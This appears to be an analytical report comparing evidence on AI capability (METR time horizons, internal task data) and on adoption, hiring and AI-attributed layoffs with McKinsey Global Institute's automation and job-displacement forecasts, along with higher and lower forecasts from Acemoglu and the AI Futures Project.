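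In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models from 228 tasks and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The recent gains are all above 30 minutes, so they are more impressive than earlier gains of the same multiple.

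MGI's model tests whether a machine has enough of each capability needed for an activity, such as preparing invoices. It does not measure how long the machine can work before losing track of the task. An AI model that reasons as well as the median person for ten minutes could pass MGI's test and still be of little use for a two-day job. Being able to work for longer therefore mostly helps machines do in practice what MGI already counted as possible in theory.

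Nonphysical work that needs no social or emotional skills makes up 42 percent of US work hours. MGI estimated in November 2025 that agents using 2024 technology could do 36 of those 42 percentage points. Perfect software for this kind of work would therefore raise the technical automation potential only from 57 to 63 percent of hours. Any further increase would have to come from better robots or from machines that are better with people, and METR's software tasks test neither.

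The experts brought forward many of their dates in 2023, but all because of the same technology, so this was closer to one large surprise than to repeated underestimates of the pace of automation. They may even have been too optimistic about physical work, since MGI's estimate of how much of it machines could do fell between 2017 and 2025, though changes in method probably explain part of the drop.

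### Why longer tasks do not mean reliable workers

A computer can check the answers to METR's main tasks, but it can't check much office work that way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR also tried models on work that needs judgment. Models designed new tests for AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models were rated "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while those from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

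The research organization Epoch AI found a similar pattern. It found AI progress speeding up on three measures. These mostly covered programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easier to train models by trial and error. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

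AI companies' internal records give a more direct comparison. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, set them against a forecast based on METR's data and a general index of model capability. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the forecast gave a length of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That was 133 times Naam's estimate for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which makes the real lengths

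26.7 hours / 133 = about 12 minutes at OpenAI

26.7 hours / 177 = about 9 minutes at Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports more favorable results. In October, the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Both results can be true, since the agents can complete nearly half of these longer tasks and still fail at more than a fifth of those that take 15 minutes. Their main weakness is reliability, even on short tasks.

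Naam responds to several objections, including that some of the tasks may have been impossible. An impossible task lowers the success rate at any length, so the true horizon could be well above 12 minutes. But it would have to be more than a hundred times that long to match the forecast.

Reliability affects MGI's estimate of displaced work more than its estimate of automated hours. If an agent gets one short task in five wrong, somebody has to check all five, so the employer saves fewer hours of labor than the agent automates. This supports MGI's decision to stop counting each automated hour as a lost hour of labor demand.

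### Robots

METR's horizons measure work on a computer, so they provide no evidence about robots. But MGI's forecast that automation will take over about 55 percent of current hours by 2035 depends on robots. With 2024 technology, agents could do only 44 percent of current hours, even if every employer used them wherever possible. To reach 55 percent without robots, agents would have to do about 85 percent of all nonphysical work, including much of the teaching, selling and managing that MGI rated as beyond them.

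The alternative is to install robots very quickly. MGI thought robots could do 13 percent of work hours, which is the work of about 20 million full-time employees. According to the International Federation of Robotics, US companies installed about 34,000 industrial robots in 2024. Even if each robot did the work of five people, the robots installed in a year would do the work of 170,000 people, and reaching 20 million at that rate would take more than a century.

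The comparison is too pessimistic because MGI also counts self-driving vehicles, kitchen machines and any other equipment that does physical work. Some of these could spread much faster than factory robots. But someone has to build each robot, and it has to work in a particular building or on a particular road. If robots spread at close to their recent pace, most of the growth in automation up to 2035 will have to come from software.

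### How much employers use AI

Surveys of AI use produce very different percentages depending on what they count. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from 3.7 percent in the fall of 2023 to 9.7 percent in August 2025. A company with one employee who uses a chatbot for advertisements counts as much as one that has automated its whole billing department. The survey can also miss employees who use AI without telling anyone.

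In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis article, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) asked workers about their hours, which is closer to what MGI measures. The table compares their results with the hours that MGI's 2023 report expected generative AI to add to automation.

| Generative AI and US work | Share of work hours |
|---|---|
| Hours in which workers used it, August 2025 | 5.7% |
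| Hours it saved, by workers' own estimates, August 2025 | 1.6% |
| Added to automation by 2030, late scenario | 1% |
| Added to automation by 2030, midpoint scenario | 8% |
| Added to automation by 2030, early scenario | 15% |

An hour of use does not equal an hour of automation in MGI's sense. Suppose a marketing assistant spends an hour with a chatbot on a brochure that used to take 80 minutes. The whole hour counts as use, but the chatbot replaced only about 20 minutes of work. If the assistant spends another hour with the chatbot on a brochure that nobody would otherwise have made, that hour replaces no current work.

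Hours saved are the better comparison, and by August 2025 they had passed the 2030 level in MGI's late scenario. Unless workers greatly overestimated their savings, that scenario was too slow for generative AI. Savings would have to grow fivefold in a little over five years, or about 35 percent a year, to reach the midpoint. Hours of use, which made up 4.1 percent of all work hours in November 2024, had been growing faster than that. If savings grew at the same rate as use, they would reach 8 percent in 2029.

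Workers' estimates of how much time AI saves them can be badly wrong. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so programmers using them today would probably do better, though their estimates may still be unreliable.

The Anthropic Economic Index, which the AI company Anthropic compiles from use of its model Claude, uses its own definitions of "automation" and "augmentation". It classes a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further involvement, and as augmentation if the user and Claude work on the task together. In the January 2026 edition, 45 percent of conversations were automation and 52 percent were augmentation. The September 2025 edition put automation at 77 percent for companies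 that built Claude into their own software.

These figures are shares of Claude's use, so they don't measure the share of US work that machines do or how labor demand changed. A lawyer who hands a whole contract to Claude may spend the saved hour on another client, which MGI would call augmentation. The difference between conversations and built-in software does suggest that automation rises as companies redesign their processes, as MGI expected.

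### The missing white-collar jobs

The strongest sign so far of an effect on jobs is in hiring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US published the study *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers retrain for an economy with AI, and about two dozen large companies and philanthropies support it, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

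The researchers projected white-collar employment to the present from its 2005 to 2019 growth and compared the result with actual employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), published by Axios, reported that the earlier trend would have produced about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that employers had never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

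The shortfall depends heavily on the assumed trend. The shortfall is 4.5 percent of the expected total, so it disappears if white-collar employment would have grown about 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI. Slower population growth could account for some of that slowdown. The researchers themselves named higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

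The timing is another reason for doubt. Employment began to fall in the spring of 2023, when very few companies used AI. The decline must therefore have started for other reasons, although AI could have prolonged it.

A second finding comes closer to testing AI's effect because it compares industries. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for entry-level workers in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average. In the economy as a whole, it had hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with AI taking over simple tasks that employers used to give to beginners. But the industries that use AI widely, such as technology, also hired unusually many people in 2021 and 2022, which raises the average used for comparison.

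If employers reduce office work mainly by not hiring, MGI's count of occupational transitions becomes harder to interpret. When 1,000 clerks leave for unrelated reasons and the employer replaces only 600, MGI's method counts a loss of 400 jobs, although nobody was forced to change occupation. Instead, the people affected are young people who would have become clerks and now have to start in other work. Their problem is getting a first job at all, which MGI's pathways between occupations do not cover.

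### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. The number of cuts attributed to AI comes from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's figures, and the totals come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*.

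| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Attributed to AI | about 55,000 | 142,393 |
| AI's share | 5% | 21% |

(The 2025 figures for AI come from the reported increase of 160 percent.)

The 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI were 2.6 times as many as a year earlier, but AI's share of all cuts rose more than fourfold because cuts for other reasons fell by half. Government cuts fell by 92 percent. The cuts attributed to AI would equal 12 percent of all job cuts in 2025.

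The monthly figures also vary widely. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November 2026, more than 16 times as many as in October. AI's capabilities did not change that much in a month, so the count mainly reflects when a few large companies announce their plans. Many of the announced cuts have not happened yet. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

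In November, insurers and makers of consumer products joined technology companies in citing AI for job cuts, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). This change may matter more than the total number of cuts. Insurance companies announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record. Insurance involves a lot of standardized office work, which MGI expects to shrink.

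The count relies on the reasons employers choose to give. "AI" sounds better to investors than "weak sales", so some companies may use it as an excuse. Challenger and the labor data firm Lightcast want employers to name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Outsiders could then check whether AI really does that work. The count can also be too low, because it leaves out companies that cut jobs without announcing it or stop hiring.

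Either way, the numbers are far below MGI's forecast of displaced work equal to 36 million FTEs in ten years. That forecast averages 3.6 million a year, about 23 times the current yearly rate of announced AI layoffs. The gap does not refute the forecast, because most of the displaced work would never lead to a layoff and much of it would come late in the decade, but the Challenger count cannot confirm the forecast either.

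### Total employment and moves between occupations

The national figures show no mass job loss. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, but that unemployment fell to 4 percent.

Slow population growth helps explain this combination. Federal Reserve economists Seth Murray and Ivan Vidangos estimated that the economy needs fewer than 10,000 new jobs a month in 2026 to keep unemployment steady, according to the recruiting firm 4 Corner Resources. The usual rule of thumb was 150,000 to 200,000. A month without job growth, once a sign of trouble, is now weak evidence of whether machines are replacing people.

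The estimate also matters for MGI's projected net gain of 5 million jobs by 2035, or about 42,000 a month. If the number needed stayed below 10,000 a month, population growth would supply workers for at most 1.2 million extra jobs in ten years. However strong demand for labor was, employers could fill the rest only if more people of working age took jobs or immigration rose again. This fits MGI's argument that there will be too few workers.

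Evidence about moves between occupations is less recent. Ruder and Sánchez (2026), in *Trends in Upward and Downward Occupational Mobility of U.S. Workers*, studied 2018 to 2024 and found that only 6.6 percent of workers in the lowest-quality occupations moved to better ones, and that mobility in 2024 was much the same as in 2018. Employers used little generative AI for most of this period, so the study cannot show AI's effect. But MGI's forecast requires workers to move up much more often than they usually do, because most of the growing jobs are well paid and most of the shrinking ones are not.

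### An economist who expects much less

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, published one of the best-known low estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20 percent of US work tasks. Another study had found that only 23 percent of the tasks that computer vision could do would be profitable to automate within ten years. Acemoglu applied this share to all the affected tasks:

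20% × 23% = 4.6% of tasks

In experiments with generative AI, labor costs on such tasks fell by an average of about 27 percent. Across the whole economy, the saving is then 4.6% × 27%, or about 1.2 percent of labor costs. Acemoglu concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, by no more than about 0.7 percent over ten years.

MGI's 2023 midpoint forecast had generative AI automating 8 percent of hours by 2030, less than twice Acemoglu's share of tasks. The forecasts differ more on how much labor automation saves. In 2023, MGI counted all 8 percent as saved labor, more than six times Acemoglu's 1.2 percent. MGI's 2026 forecast implies that labor demand falls by only 38 percent of the hours automated. At that ratio, automating 8 percent of hours would reduce labor demand by about 3 percent, two and a half times Acemoglu's figure.

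Acemoglu's forecast depends on the assumption that only 23 percent of the tasks AI could do will be profitable to automate within a decade. That figure comes from computer vision, which often needs cameras and a system built for one workplace. A chatbot costs little and can do many tasks, so a higher share seems likely for office work. In August 2025, workers reported saving 1.6 percent of their hours, already more than the forecast's 1.2 percent. Self-reported savings are weak evidence and may not lead to more output, but the forecast now looks too low for generative AI.

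### Forecasters who expect much more

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects far faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

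This forecast depends on AI speeding up its own development. MGI's model does not include this feedback. Its experts estimate when each capability will arrive, and a breakthrough in one does not make the others arrive sooner. If AI doubled the pace of research from now on, a capability expected in 2034 would arrive around 2030.

The authors' main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. METR had published such an estimate for Anthropic earlier in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes it as finding that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot examine much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration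 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Naam objects that faster progress on benchmarks has not carried over to ordinary work. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than in the AI Futures Project's original scenario. Four months is too short to establish a trend, and one company's tasks may be unusual. But if AI stays unreliable at the practical work of research, it will speed up research less.

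Even if the AI Futures Project is right about capabilities, machines would not do nearly all work by 2035 under MGI's model, because it adds delays before employers adopt a technology. If machines matched top experts at the end of 2027 and then spread in eight years, as the fastest earlier technology MGI studied did, they would reach nearly all their users around 2036, plus the time needed to develop the products.

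The two forecasts therefore also differ on whether these delays would still apply. An AI system that can do an expert's job could help write software, redesign workflows and train staff, all of which slow adoption today. It could do much less about a hospital's licensing rules, a customer who insists on a human lawyer, or the time it takes to build a factory for robots.
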